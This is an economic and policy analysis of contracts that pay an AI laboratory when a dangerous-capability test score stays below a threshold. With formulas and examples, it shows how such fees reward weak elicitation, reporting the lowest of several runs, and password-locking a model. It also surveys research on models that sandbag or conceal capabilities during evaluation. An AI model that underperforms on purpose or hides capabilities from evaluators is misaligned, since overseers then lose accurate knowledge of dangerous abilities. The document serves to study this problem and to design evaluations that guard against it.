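# Contractor fees tied to dangerous-capability test results, and the incentive to under-elicit or sandbag

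## The contract, the capability threshold and the test

A threshold fee is a payment that is due only if a measured score stays below an agreed limit. A government, or a joint project of several governments, could include one in a contract with a private artificial intelligence (AI) laboratory. The client (the government or project) would want a useful model that cannot, for example, break into computer networks or help somebody make a weapon, so it could offer the contractor (the laboratory) extra money if the finished model did badly on a test of such abilities. But a model can do badly on a test it could pass, and a laboratory that runs its own test has much control over whether that happens.

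Suppose a client pays a contractor to build a general-purpose model, plus a fee of 20 million dollars if the model scores below 50 out of 100 on a cyberattack test. At 50 or above, the fee is zero. The contractor runs the test, decides how much effort to put into drawing out the model's capabilities, and reports the score. This contract is hypothetical. No real agreement with exactly these terms has turned up, so it has no track record.

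### What the test measures

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something harmful. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists the abilities such tests should cover: cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear knowledge, manipulation, deception, AI research and unconstrained autonomy. The capability threshold, here 50, is the score at which the client counts the model as dangerous.

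The cyberattack test might resemble either of two existing tests from the UK government's AI Security Institute. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) draws on results from both. The first is a set of 71 capture-the-flag tasks, in which the model has to break into a deliberately vulnerable system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The second, The Last Ones, is a single long attack on a simulated network, scored by how many of 32 steps the model completes. A model that completed 16 steps would score 50 out of 100.

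The score also depends on elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can. The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes the usual techniques. Testers can prompt the model to break a task into parts. They can give it a command line, a Python interpreter or an internet connection. They can collect many answers and keep the best one, have several copies of the model criticise each other's work, or put the model inside a scaffold, software that takes it through a task in repeated steps. Some testers also fine-tune the model by training it further on the kind of task in the test.

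The computing budget also affects test results. Models read and write text in small units called tokens, and testers usually cap how many a model may use on one task. McFadyen and colleagues raised the caps, let models replace earlier work with a summary when it grew too long to process at once, and let them submit answers repeatedly. They did this because a model that fails under a tight cap may only have run out of budget. The contractor in the example could set a low cap, allow one attempt per task and do without the scaffold, and each choice would look like an ordinary way to save money.

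Latent capability is what the model could do under the best elicitation that a relevant user could apply. It depends on which user is relevant, because a lone criminal and a state's cyber service differ in skill, subject knowledge and computing power, and would get different results from the same model. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's safety framework, under which the effort testers put into elicitation should reflect the resources of the attackers they are worried about. A client that writes "below 50" into a contract without naming an attacker has left latent capability undefined.

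The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's latent capability and its score on a given test. If a competent criminal group could get the model in the example to 70 and the contractor's test puts it at 40, the gap is 30 points and the contractor collects its 20 million dollars. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, holds that a claim based on such a score describes only a testing configuration unless it comes with an account of the elicitation.

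Under-elicitation means testing with less elicitation than the purpose of the test requires, whether by neglect or by design. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), an appendix to the EU's AI Code of Practice requires signatories to use elicitation methods that are at least state of the art, minimise under-elicitation, and match what misusers could do. The institute, an advocacy group, also compared what eight laboratories disclosed about their methods. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported at least some of their techniques, though OpenAI did not specify which evaluations had involved its custom post-training, scaffolding and prompting. The institute found no mention of elicitation for Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba. The comparison covers 2025 models, and practice may have changed since. A client that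 received only a score from a laboratory, with no account of the elicitation used, could not estimate how far the score understated the model's capability.

### Two readings of a low score

A score of 40 on the cyberattack test may mean that the model cannot carry out the attacks, or that nobody elicited the ability. A high score is far less ambiguous, because a model that has completed an attack is clearly able to do so. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that evaluations can set a lower bound on capability but not an upper one, since testers have no principled way to know that they have elicited everything. Their example is GPT-4 Turbo, an older model, whose success rate on one class of software flaw rose from 5% to 71% when other researchers gave it a better scaffold. The newer *Singapore Consensus* agrees that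 current tests are not sufficient to rule out a harmful capability. A threshold fee therefore pays for a low score, which is the hardest result to interpret.

It does not follow that low scores are worthless. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a preprint from the research arm of a security company, argues that one can calculate how much a clean result proves. The calculation needs two probabilities. Let q₁ be the chance that the test produces a score of 50 or more if the model really is dangerous, and q₀ the chance that it does so if the model is not. A score below 50 then multiplies the odds that the model is dangerous by

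(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀).

Suppose the client initially thinks the model is equally likely to be dangerous or safe. With a strong test, where q₁ is 0.9 and q₀ is 0.1 (Kaur's illustrative values), the multiplier is one ninth, and a low score reduces the probability of danger from 50% to 10%. If the contractor instead tests so weakly that a dangerous model reaches 50 only one time in five, while q₀ stays at 0.1, the multiplier is eight ninths. A low score then reduces the probability only to about 47%, so the client learns almost nothing. Both tests can return a score of 40, and the fee is the same either way.

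These numbers are invented, and no client would know q₁ or q₀ precisely. The structure of the argument is still sound, and it shows how the contractor can influence the result, because whoever chooses the elicitation procedure determines q₁. Kaur points out that an observed rate of harmful output depends on the elicitation procedure, the scoring rule, the assumed attacker and the sampling method as well as on the model, so changing any of these can change the rate even if the model stays the same.

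### Where a falsely low score comes from

Weak testing is the simplest reason a model scores below its capability. The model does as well as it can under poor test conditions. The remedy in this case is at least easy to describe, because testing again with more effort raises the score.

In sandbagging, the model itself underperforms on a test it could do better on. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, define it as a model concealing its true capabilities. A developer can cause this deliberately by password-locking the model, which means training it to perform poorly unless the prompt contains a particular string of text that restores its full ability. Researchers build such models to practise detecting them. Taylor and colleagues accepted a model as a sandbagger for their experiment only if the password raised its score on some task by at least 10 percentage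 points, which ruled out models that had merely lost the ability. A contractor could use the same method to deliver a model that scores, say, 40 when the client tests it and 70 when someone supplies the password.

Developers can also train a model to underperform without intending to. Taylor and colleagues describe shallow unlearning, for example, where a developer tries to remove a dangerous ability but only hides it. This is a problem for the threshold fee because an honest contractor might try unlearning to earn it. The contractor would then report a low score in good faith, and the client would own a model whose dangerous ability a later user could restore with a little more training.

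The remaining possibility is that the model underperforms without being prompted or trained to. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) distinguishes hiding a capability to avoid deployment restrictions from withholding effort on safety work such as security review. Only the first kind of sandbagging directly affects the fee. Taylor and colleagues judged that leading models already had many of the prerequisites, since they can behave differently under evaluation and can lower their performance to resemble a weaker system. A contractor whose model does this has done nothing wrong and may not know about it, but stands to lose 20 million dollars by investigating.

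### How governments pay contractors

Governments have long tied fees to results, and the United States publishes its rules for doing so in some detail. The Congressional Research Service's *Types of Federal Procurement Contracts* (2026) uses made-up figures to explain the main contract types.

Under a fixed-price contract, the government pays an agreed sum and the contractor keeps whatever it does not spend. A firm paid $100 million for software that costs it $90 million to deliver makes $10 million. Under a cost-plus-fixed-fee contract, the government reimburses allowable costs and adds a set fee, say $2 million, which stays the same if the work runs over budget.

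An incentive fee is calculated by formula. With a target cost of 200 million dollars, a target fee of 16 million and an even split of savings and overruns, a contractor that finishes at 190 million earns a fee of 21 million, and one that finishes at 210 million earns 11 million. For an award fee, officials judge the contractor's work against stated criteria and pay out a share of a pool. A rating of "very good" might bring 8 million dollars out of 10 million.

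The threshold fee is a type of incentive fee. It most closely resembles the performance incentive, which *FAR Overhaul*, the current text of the US Federal Acquisition Regulation, illustrates with a missile's range, an aircraft's speed and an engine's thrust. In those examples the contractor wants a high result, so it has a strong reason to show the product at its best. The threshold fee rewards a low result. It is also all or nothing, whereas under the usual formula the fee rises and falls with the result.

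An American agency could probably use such a fee, because the regulation permits contract types it does not describe if they serve the government's interests and no law forbids them. Any incentive contract must also include an incentive or constraint on cost. Current policy is also favourable. In *GSA RFO Deviation Part 16 Supplement 1*, a memorandum to federal contracting staff, Koses reports that an executive order of April 30, 2026 made fixed-price contracts "with performance-based considerations" the default. In *FAR Council Updates Class Deviation Text for Part 16*, the law firm Wiley expects this to make fixed-price contracts with performance-based fees more common.

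An older version of the regulation, *16.402-2 Performance incentives*, required the contract to be as specific as possible about testing conditions, the precision of instruments and the interpretation of data. The corresponding passage of *FAR Overhaul* omits that requirement. This may matter little for a missile, but testing conditions can determine whether a language model scores above or below 50.

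### The case for a threshold fee

The threshold fee is simple to run. The US Government Accountability Office's *Defense Acquisitions* (2005) describes an award-fee process that involves a board that typically meets twice a year, briefings, a recommendation, a senior official's decision and a possible appeal. It found that even after these steps, officials tended to pay out most of the money. A formula fee requires a contracting officer to compare a result with a target. The threshold fee requires even less, because it involves only one test result and one threshold.

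A fee tied to a test result is also easy to check. Both sides know in advance which result earns the fee, and an auditor or a parliamentary committee can see afterwards whether the client paid according to the terms. If the fee depended instead on an official's judgement that a laboratory had been "sufficiently careful", the official would be harder to hold to account, and a large contractor could more easily pressure them.

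The most important argument for the fee is that it rewards restraint. Skill at finding security flaws is useful to paying customers who write and maintain software, so a laboratory that keeps this skill out of its model loses business. If the lost business is worth 12 million dollars, the fee leaves the laboratory 8 million better off instead of 12 million worse off. The client also does not have to specify a method. The laboratory can filter its training data, remove the ability afterwards or build a smaller model, and it knows better than the client which of these costs least. This argument assumes that the test score tracks the capability, which the fee itself does not ensure.

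A defender of the fee could add that low scores are already worth money. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have all published safety frameworks that rely on evaluation results, and Taylor and colleagues note that such results are widely used to trigger conditional safety plans. A model that scores high may need stronger safeguards before release, and these take time and money. The savings from a low score are not a fee and are hard to estimate from outside, but they mean that a laboratory under contract would probably prefer a low score even before the client offered to pay for one.

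## How a fee for low scores changes what the contractor does

The contractor in the example knows the fee terms before it decides how hard to test. A short formula describes that decision and shows how much money is at stake for different models.

### The contractor's expected profit

Let e stand for the effort that the contractor puts into elicitation, and let μ(e) be the average score the model would get over many runs at that level of effort. The average rises with e. A single run will come out somewhat above or below the average, and σ, the standard deviation, gives the typical size of the difference. F is the fee (20 million dollars), T is the capability threshold (50) and c(e) is the cost of the elicitation. If the random variation follows a bell curve, the contractor's expected profit from the test is

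F · Φ((T − μ(e)) / σ) − c(e).

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution function, which converts a distance in standard deviations into a probability. Here it gives the chance that the score is below the threshold. That chance is 50% when the average score equals the threshold, and it approaches 100% as the average falls.

More effort raises μ(e), which makes the fee less likely, and it also raises c(e). Both changes cost the contractor money. Unlike an ordinary contract, this one gives the contractor no earnings from effort to weigh against the expense, so on these terms alone it does best with the least elicitation the contract allows. Only fear of detection, concern for its reputation or conscience would make it do more.

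Suppose the model averages 56 under full elicitation and σ is 4. To earn the fee, the contractor needs a run at least 1.5 standard deviations below the average, which happens 6.7% of the time, so its expected fee is about $1.3 million. If weaker testing lowers the average by 12 points, to 44, the chance of earning the fee rises to 93.3% and the expected fee to $18.7 million. The contractor gains about $17.3 million, plus whatever it saved on testing, although the model hasn't changed. Twelve points is small compared with what a better scaffold added in the GPT-4 Turbo case.

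The value of 4 for σ suits a small test better than a large one. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran several AI coding agents ten times each on the same 500 programming tasks and found that scores had standard deviations of roughly 1 to 2 points. Scores on smaller tests vary more. In *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026), scores on benchmarks of 50 to 127 tasks moved by 2.7 to 5.3 points when the developers repeated the training, mostly because of sampling noise in the tests. On one 50-task benchmark, two evaluations of the same model differed by about 11 points. The AI Security Institute's set of 71 capture-the-flag tasks is similar in size to these benchmarks, so 4 is a reasonable guess for a test like it.

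The client offers the fee to pay for restraint. Suppose the contractor removes enough of the dangerous ability to bring the fully elicited average from 56 down to 44, and loses 12 million dollars of business as a result. Its expected fee is 18.7 million, so it comes out 6.7 million ahead, compared with the 1.3 million it could expect from leaving the model alone and testing it fully. The fee would therefore work as intended if the contractor had no control over elicitation. But testing the unchanged model weakly brings in the same 18.7 million with no lost business. The contractor earns 12 million dollars more that way than through restraint, and the client pays just as much for a more dangerous model.

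### Which models create the temptation

The gain from weak testing depends on how far the model is from the threshold. The table shows what a 12-point reduction is worth for models of different ability, with the same fee, threshold and standard deviation.

| Average score under full elicitation | Chance of the fee with full elicitation | Chance with 12 points off | Gain in expected fee |
|---|---|---|---|
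| 40 | 99.4% | almost 100% | $0.1 million |
| 50 | 50% | 99.9% | $10.0 million |
| 56 | 6.7% | 93.3% | $17.3 million |
| 62 | 0.1% | 50% | $10.0 million |
| 70 | almost 0% | 2.3% | $0.5 million |
| 80 | almost 0% | 0.0003% | about $70 |

The example average of 56 is the worst case for a 12-point reduction because the reduction moves it from 1.5 standard deviations above the threshold to 1.5 below. A model that averages 40 earns the fee without any reduction, so its developer can test it properly and still be paid. When the average is exactly 50, lowering the score by each further point is worth about 2 million dollars.

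At 80, weak testing of this kind doesn't help the contractor. The model's score would have to fall by 36 points to give the same 93.3% chance, so a contractor that wanted the fee would need stronger means, such as password-locking the model. The contractor could also actually remove the ability, or give up the fee and sell the model as it is. The fee therefore distorts testing most for borderline models, which are the ones the client most needs to test accurately.

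Less elicitation never reduces the contractor's expected fee, whatever the model's true average score. A contractor that does not know whether its model would score 40 or 80 therefore still has no financial reason to test harder, and it can under-elicit without ever having seen a high score.

### Running the test more than once

A contractor can also improve its chances of earning the fee without weakening the test. Suppose it elicits fully, so that the average stays at 56, but runs the test five times and reports only the lowest score. Each run has a 93.3% chance of scoring 50 or above, so the chance that all five do is 0.933 to the fifth power, or about 71%. That leaves a 29% chance that at least one run falls below 50, which raises the expected fee from 1.3 million dollars to 5.8 million. With ten runs, the chance of at least one score below 50 is about 50%. The reported score is real,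 and an auditor who recalculated it from that run's logs would find no error.

Developers have done something similar on public leaderboards, where they want the highest score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by asking users to choose between two anonymous answers, let some companies test many variants in private and publish only the best result. Meta had 27 private variants on the site in the weeks before it released Llama 4. To test the effect of chance, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one model under different names. The copies received ratings of 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. The margins of error overlap, so the difference may be due to chance, but a developer that can discard the lower rating still benefits from it.

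The 29% figure assumes that the five runs are independent, which is roughly right for repeated runs of one model on a fixed set of tasks. The assumption is wrong when a contractor tests several variants of its model and delivers the one with the lowest score, because related variants tend to fail on the same tasks. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculate that 27 related variants need the same statistical correction as between 5 and 19 independent ones, depending on how strongly their scores are correlated. In the example, 27 independent variants would give an 85% chance of at least one score below 50, while 5 to 19 would give a chance of 29% to 73%. That range is only approximate, since Yang and Chen's calculation concerns a model's lead over a rival, but even 29% is more than four times the chance from a single run.

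Singh and colleagues recommend that the leaderboard publish every score permanently and limit the number of private variants. A client could likewise require the contractor to fix the number of runs in advance and report all of them. The client would still have to rely on the contractor to disclose any practice runs, because the contractor has the model and the tasks.

### When the contractor prefers a noisy test

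The contractor also benefits from a larger σ when the average is above the threshold and from a smaller σ when it is below. With an average of 56, doubling σ from 4 to 8 raises the chance of the fee from 6.7% to 22.7%, which adds 3.2 million dollars to the expected fee, while halving σ to 2 lowers the chance to 0.1%. With an average of 44, doubling σ cuts the chance from 93.3% to 77.3%, and halving it raises the chance to 99.9%. A contractor above the threshold therefore wants a short test with few tasks and a single run, while one below it wants many tasks and an average over several runs.

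Economists have studied the first of these preferences in general terms. Barron, Georgiadis and Swinkels (2018), in *Optimal Contracts with a Risk-Taking Agent*, consider an agent who privately sees the result of the work and can then add random variation to it before the client measures it, as long as the average stays the same. The agent does this whenever gambling pays more on average than leaving the result unchanged.

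An all-or-nothing fee creates a large opportunity for such gambles. Barron and colleagues assume that the agent can choose any gamble that leaves the average unchanged. With the model at 56, it would choose an 88% chance of a score just under 50 and a 12% chance of a score of 100, for an expected fee of 17.6 million dollars. No real test would let a contractor arrange this, so the figure is an upper limit. Barron and colleagues find that if the agent is indifferent to risk, the client does best with pay that changes in a straight line with the result, because gambling then gains the agent nothing. Because their agent can add variation but cannot remove it, this finding supports only the claim about contractors above the threshold. The claim about those below it rests on the formula.

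A contractor that has already used weak elicitation to bring its average score down to 44 wants a more precise test, because random variation can now only cost it the fee. A request for more precision therefore doesn't show that the model is safe.

### What other models of strategic testing add

Most published work on how developers respond to tests assumes that they want high scores. In *Leaderboard Incentives* (2026), by Chen, Zhang and Hardt, each developer has a model with some underlying quality, can put effort into training aimed at the benchmark to raise its score, and is rewarded according to rank. Chen and colleagues prove that current benchmarks generally allow no Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no developer could gain by changing only its own choice. This result does not apply to a contractor facing a fixed threshold, because the contractor has no rival to overtake and can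 settle on minimal effort.

Their remedy, which is more relevant here, is for the evaluator to train every model on the same task data before the test. Extra training by the developers then adds so little that they stop paying for it, and the ranking reflects the models' quality. In a case study, after 3,000 steps of this shared training, a developer would have needed at least 384,668 further steps to change the ranking. Under a threshold fee, the same procedure would guarantee a minimum of elicitation however little the contractor did. But the analysis assumes that developers can only add training, so it does not cover a contractor that trains its model to resist elicitation.

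Another common proposal is to keep the test secret. Truong, Wang and colleagues show in *Strategic Evaluation* that a developer who cannot predict which tasks will come up has reason to improve its model broadly instead of concentrating on a published list. In *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018) study a worker with two tasks who does not know which one will earn more. A cautious worker divides effort more evenly, but the employer has to pay higher wages to make up for the added uncertainty. An open scheme does better if the worker does not mind risk much, which may be true of a large laboratory with 20 million dollars at stake.

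Keeping the test tasks secret would still help against a contractor that lowers capability narrowly. A contractor that does not know which attacks the client will test has to remove the ability to carry out all of them. Secrecy would not prevent weak elicitation, because a tight token cap lowers the score on every task.

Formal models with a safety threshold often leave out the problem of measuring safety. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025), by Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, a regulator sets minimum safety levels for the developer of a general-purpose AI model, for the firms that adapt it, or for both. A weak requirement on the adapting firms alone can make the final product less safe, because the developer leaves the safety work to them. A contractor might similarly do less safety work if it knew that government agencies would have to secure the model afterwards.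 But the regulator in the paper enforces safety levels directly, without a test that the developer could game.

*Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (2024) studies an arrangement closer to the threshold fee. An applicant decides whether to pay for a trial, and earns a reward if a statistic from the trial falls below a published limit. Like the contractor, the applicant benefits from a low number. The statistic is typically a p-value, the probability of getting evidence at least as strong if the proposal does not work. If the limit is 5%, an ineffective proposal passes at most 5% of the time. The contractor's capability test has no such cap on how often a dangerous model passes, and in the example the choice of elicitation moved that rate from 6.7% to 93.3%.

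Other models include a player who wants a low score, but that player is the AI. *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* (Dyer, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, 2025) describes a dangerous AI that faces 50 rounds of testing. The evaluators stop the AI if its running total of danger points reaches a limit. Otherwise they release it, and it can do as it likes for a further period. An AI that plays this game optimally chooses less dangerous actions during the test than it would prefer, and it becomes more willing to hold back as the period after release gets longer or more rewarding. The same reasoning applies to a contractor, with the fee in place of release, so the larger F is, the more the contractor will give up to stay below T.

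The most general result comes from *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026), which assumes that an AI can conceal a capability but cannot fake one it lacks. In its model, evaluators certify a level of capability and then decide how much the AI may do. The paper shows that the AI will reveal its true level only if a higher certified level never brings tighter limits, because otherwise a more capable AI gains by appearing less capable.

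If the contractor takes the place of the AI and money takes the place of permissions, the threshold fee breaks the condition, because a certified score of 49 earns 20 million dollars and a score of 51 earns nothing. For a model above the threshold, no choice of F or T would make honest testing more profitable, short of setting the fee to zero or moving the threshold out of reach. This argument assumes that concealment costs nothing and that nobody discovers it. The paper is also a preliminary draft about AI agents, so applying it to laboratories extends it. The extension is small, though, because a laboratory can certainly withhold elicitation and cannot easily fake a successful cyberattack in front of an expert.

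In the basic game in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025), a well-designed test is one that the AI cannot tell apart from real use. This defence against a strategic AI does not work against a strategic contractor, because the contractor schedules it and so always knows when the test is running.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula contains only the fee and the cost of testing, but a real laboratory would also consider its reputation. If the contractor in the example sees a one-in-ten chance that somebody will expose its weak testing, honesty pays better only if exposure would lose it more than about $173 million in future business. A large company that sells to many governments could conceivably lose that much. But exposure requires another party to test the same model harder, and even then the contractor can say it was saving money. Concern for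 reputation probably deters a laboratory more from outright fraud, such as password-locking a model, than from setting a low token cap.

Repeated contracts strengthen this restraint, because a client that becomes suspicious can refuse to renew. But Truong and colleagues find that secret tasks become less useful as a developer sees more of them, unless the evaluator keeps adding new kinds. A contractor in its third year could have learned which attacks the client tests for, and could remove only those.

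Repetition does not let the client test as intensively as it likes, either. *Dynamic Test Design* (Cetemen and Dilmé, 2026) studies a client who keeps an agent on probation and chooses a new test at each moment, without being able to commit to later decisions. A bad agent can spend resources to manipulate the evidence and look like a good one. The client can deter this only by limiting how much it tries to learn at a time, so it is slow to learn whether the agent is good. In most circumstances it ends up with one-sided tests, which can produce either a pass that leads to hiring or a failure that leads to dismissal, but not both. The client in the example has less control than this one, because it has left the design of the tests to the contractor.

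A court might hold the contractor liable if the model later helps somebody carry out an attack. The size of that risk depends on what the model can really do, so the contractor has a reason to find out, at least in private. But it also has a reason not to find out if the law treats a company more harshly for harm that it knew could happen.

The formula also treats the laboratory as a single decision-maker, but engineers run the tests, and some may refuse to weaken a test or may report it to the client. Password-locking a model takes a training run and several people who understand its purpose. But a manager can lower a token cap just by cutting a budget, and the people running the test may not know why. Staff are therefore more likely to stop the methods a contractor would need for a model at 80 than the weak testing that is enough for a model at 56.

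## Why a more precise test does not fix the fee

A client that distrusts a low score might ask for a more precise test, with more tasks and more runs. In the example, averaging four independent runs would halve σ from 4 points to 2, so luck would rarely decide whether the contractor earns the fee. But the contractor's gain from weak testing, which lowers the average score from 56 to 44, would rise from $17.3 million to $19.9 million.

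The more precise test therefore makes weak testing more profitable. Economists have a general explanation for this, which the client can also use to work out how strong a fee to offer, if any.

### Paying for one task among several

Older theories of incentive pay mostly considered a worker with a single task. The employer ties pay to results, and limits this only because luck affects results and workers dislike unpredictable pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, considered a worker with several tasks, some easier to measure than others. A bonus for one task then also changes how the worker divides attention among all of them. Their opening example is a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics preferred a fixed wage because they expected teachers to drill basic skills and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing,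 and Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the critics can be right.

One of their proofs concerns a builder who renovates a house. The owner can measure punctuality but not attention to detail, and a job done with no attention to detail is worth nothing to the owner. The builder is willing to do a certain amount of work without a bonus and does not mind how that time is divided. A bonus for punctuality would lead the builder to spend all the time on punctuality, while under a fixed price the builder has no reason to refuse a sensible division. The best linear contract therefore contains no bonus, however accurately the owner can measure the completion date and even if the builder is indifferent to risk.

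For the AI contractor, thorough elicitation corresponds to the builder's attention to detail. The incentive problem is worse for the AI contractor because neglecting elicitation also improves the test result that the fee pays for. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention this possibility in a footnote. If an agent can waste resources manipulating the measure, the best incentive must balance that waste against the genuine work it encourages, even when the measure has no random error.

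Their evidence comes from restaurant franchising. When they wrote, McDonald's and Burger King owned about 30% of their restaurants and franchised the rest. A franchisee kept at least 90% of sales, while the manager of a company-owned restaurant typically received no explicit bonus for sales or profit. Holmstrom and Milgrom attribute the difference to who owns the restaurant's long-term value, which is hard to measure. A salaried manager with a large sales bonus might let that value decline, but a franchisee would bear the loss. This pattern fits the theory but doesn't test it, since other differences between the two kinds of restaurant could also explain it. The AI contractor resembles the salaried manager, because most of the harm from an undetected capability would fall on the client and the public.

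Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, applied the same reasoning to how developers reward AI systems in training. They concluded that a designer may sometimes do better not to reward an easily measured outcome if other important outcomes cannot be rewarded. A client deciding how to pay a laboratory faces the same choice.

### Noise and distortion

Baker (1992), in *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement*, found that contracts that tie pay to something other than what the employer wants generally fail to produce ideal effort, even when the worker doesn't mind risk. In *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (2002), Baker described a performance measure by two separate properties.

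One property is risk, which comes from noise, random variation the contractor does not control. Noise costs money because a cautious contractor wants extra pay to accept an unpredictable fee. The other property is distortion, the degree to which actions that improve the measure differ from actions that serve the client.

A test score can be noisy, easy for the contractor to lower, or both. A test of 10,000 tasks under a tight token cap would give almost the same score every time, but the contractor could lower that score by tightening the cap. Scores on a five-task test run by a skilled outsider would vary a lot between runs, but the contractor could do little to lower them except make the model less capable.

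Distortion can also be described geometrically, using two arrows. One represents how much each action is worth to the client, and the other how much each action improves the measure. Congruence, the opposite of distortion, depends on the angle between them. When the arrows point the same way, a fee based on the measure encourages the right mix of actions, but when they are at right angles, the effort it encourages is worth nothing to the client overall.

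Baker used the cosine of this angle as the measure of congruence. Budde (2006), in *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks*, squares it, which allows a simple breakdown:

surplus = best possible surplus × congruence × precision.

The surplus is the contract's total value to both parties, minus the contractor's costs. Congruence and precision each lie between 0 and 1. More precision cannot make up for low congruence, because precision multiplies the rest of the surplus formula by at most 1.

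### The best fee when the contractor can hide a capability

Suppose the contractor can do two things. It can put effort a₁ into removing the dangerous capability, for instance by filtering the training data, and effort a₂ into hiding it, for instance by withholding elicitation or password-locking the model. The client values the result at

a₁ − k·a₂.

Here k is the harm from one unit of hiding, compared with the benefit from one unit of removal. Hiding harms the client because a client that believes a falsely low score may leave out safeguards it needs. The score falls by

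a₁ + m·a₂ + ε,

where m is how far a unit of hiding lowers the score, compared with a unit of removal, and ε is noise with variance σ². The contractor's costs are ½(a₁² + a₂²), so each further unit of effort costs more than the one before.

The client pays a fixed sum plus an amount b for each unit by which the score falls. The contractor adds effort until another unit costs as much as it earns. It therefore chooses a₁ = b and a₂ = bm. If r is the contractor's aversion to risk, it also needs compensation worth ½rσ²b² for accepting a variable fee. Subtracting these costs from the client's value gives the surplus:

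b(1 − km) − ½b²(1 + m² + rσ²).

The fixed sum drops out because it only moves money from one party to the other. The surplus is largest when

b* = (1 − km) / (1 + m² + rσ²),

and it then equals ½(1 − km)² / (1 + m² + rσ²). Budde gives the general version for any number of actions and credits it to a 1994 paper by Feltham and Xie.

The noise term σ² appears only in the denominator, so noise can shrink the best fee but cannot bring it to zero. Hiding can reduce the fee to zero because it enters the numerator through the product km.

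For example, let k = 0.5, m = 1 and rσ² = 0.5. Hiding then lowers the score as effectively as removal does, and each unit of hiding harms the client half as much as a unit of removal benefits it. The best fee strength is 0.2 and the surplus is 0.05. The table shows what happens when the client improves the test in different ways and adjusts the fee to match.

| Test | Best fee strength, b* | Hiding effort | Surplus |
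|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.050 |
| Noise variance cut to a quarter | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.059 |
| No noise | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.0625 |
| Hiding 10% less effective (m = 0.9) | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.065 |
| Hiding has no effect on the score (m = 0) | 0.67 | 0 | 0.33 |
| No noise and m = 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.50 |

Removing all the noise from the test raises the surplus by a quarter. Making hiding 10% less effective raises it slightly more than that, and making hiding useless raises it more than sixfold, even if the test stays as noisy as before.

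Budde's breakdown multiplies the best possible surplus by congruence and precision. The best possible surplus is 0.625, which would require the contractor to put effort into revealing what the model can do instead of hiding it. Congruence is 0.1 because the arrows are about 72 degrees apart, and precision is 0.8, so the product is 0.05. Distortion removes nine-tenths of the possible surplus, and noise removes a fifth of what is left.

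When km reaches 1, the arrows are at right angles and the best fee is zero. This happens if a unit of hiding harms the client as much as a unit of removal helps, and both lower the score equally (k = 1, m = 1). It also happens if the harm is half as large but hiding lowers the score twice as much as removal does (k = 0.5, m = 2). Above 1, the formula gives a negative fee, so the client would be paying for a high score and a more dangerous model. If the client rules that out, a fixed payment is the best it can do with this measure.

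A client can also do harm by offering too much. In the starting case, any fee stronger than 0.4 leaves the parties worse off than no fee. Suppose the client overlooks hiding and uses the single-task formula, 1/(1 + rσ²). It sets the fee at 0.67, and the surplus is −0.22. If it then buys a perfectly precise test, the same formula gives a fee of 1, and the surplus falls to −0.5. The better test makes this client worse off because the client responds to the extra precision by paying more for a score that the contractor can manipulate.

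All these values are invented, and a client would find k and m hard to estimate. It would learn something about m by testing one model under several conditions, but k depends on what the client would do differently if it knew the model's true capability.

### What more tasks and more runs achieve

Adding tasks, repeating runs and narrowing confidence intervals all reduce the effect of σ². Quadrupling the number of independent tasks of the same kind cuts the noise variance to about a quarter. In the table, this raises the surplus from 0.050 to 0.059, but no number of tasks can raise it above 0.0625.

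Extra tasks do not change m, because a tight token cap or a missing scaffold affects the new tasks as well as the old ones. A confidence interval shows how much the score would vary if testers repeated the same procedure. A score of 40, plus or minus 1, may accurately estimate how the model performs with one attempt and a small budget, yet still be 30 points below what a competent attacker could get from the model.

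For a large laboratory, precision may matter even less than the table suggests. Noise enters the formula only through rσ², and r is close to zero for a company that can comfortably risk 20 million dollars. Its best linear fee is already about 0.25, and a more precise test adds almost nothing to the surplus.

Precision does help against luck and selective reporting. If a contractor does five fully elicited runs and reports only the lowest score, halving σ cuts its chance of earning the fee from 29% to below 1%. A client that worries mainly about a contractor rerunning an otherwise honest test should therefore pay for more tasks.

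To reduce distortion, the client needs a measure that responds differently to hiding. Budde (2007), in *Performance Measure Congruity and the Balanced Scorecard*, studies contracts that use several measures. Budde calls a set of measures balanced if no change in the agent's actions can move one measure without changing another measure or the employer's objective. A linear contract that uses a balanced set can produce ideal effort if the agent does not mind risk.

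A single capability score fails this condition. The contractor can lower the score by removing some of the dangerous capability and hiding enough of it to leave the client no better off. Scores on another thousand tasks of the same kind would fall too, but a separate measure of how thoroughly the contractor elicited the model would not track the score in this way.

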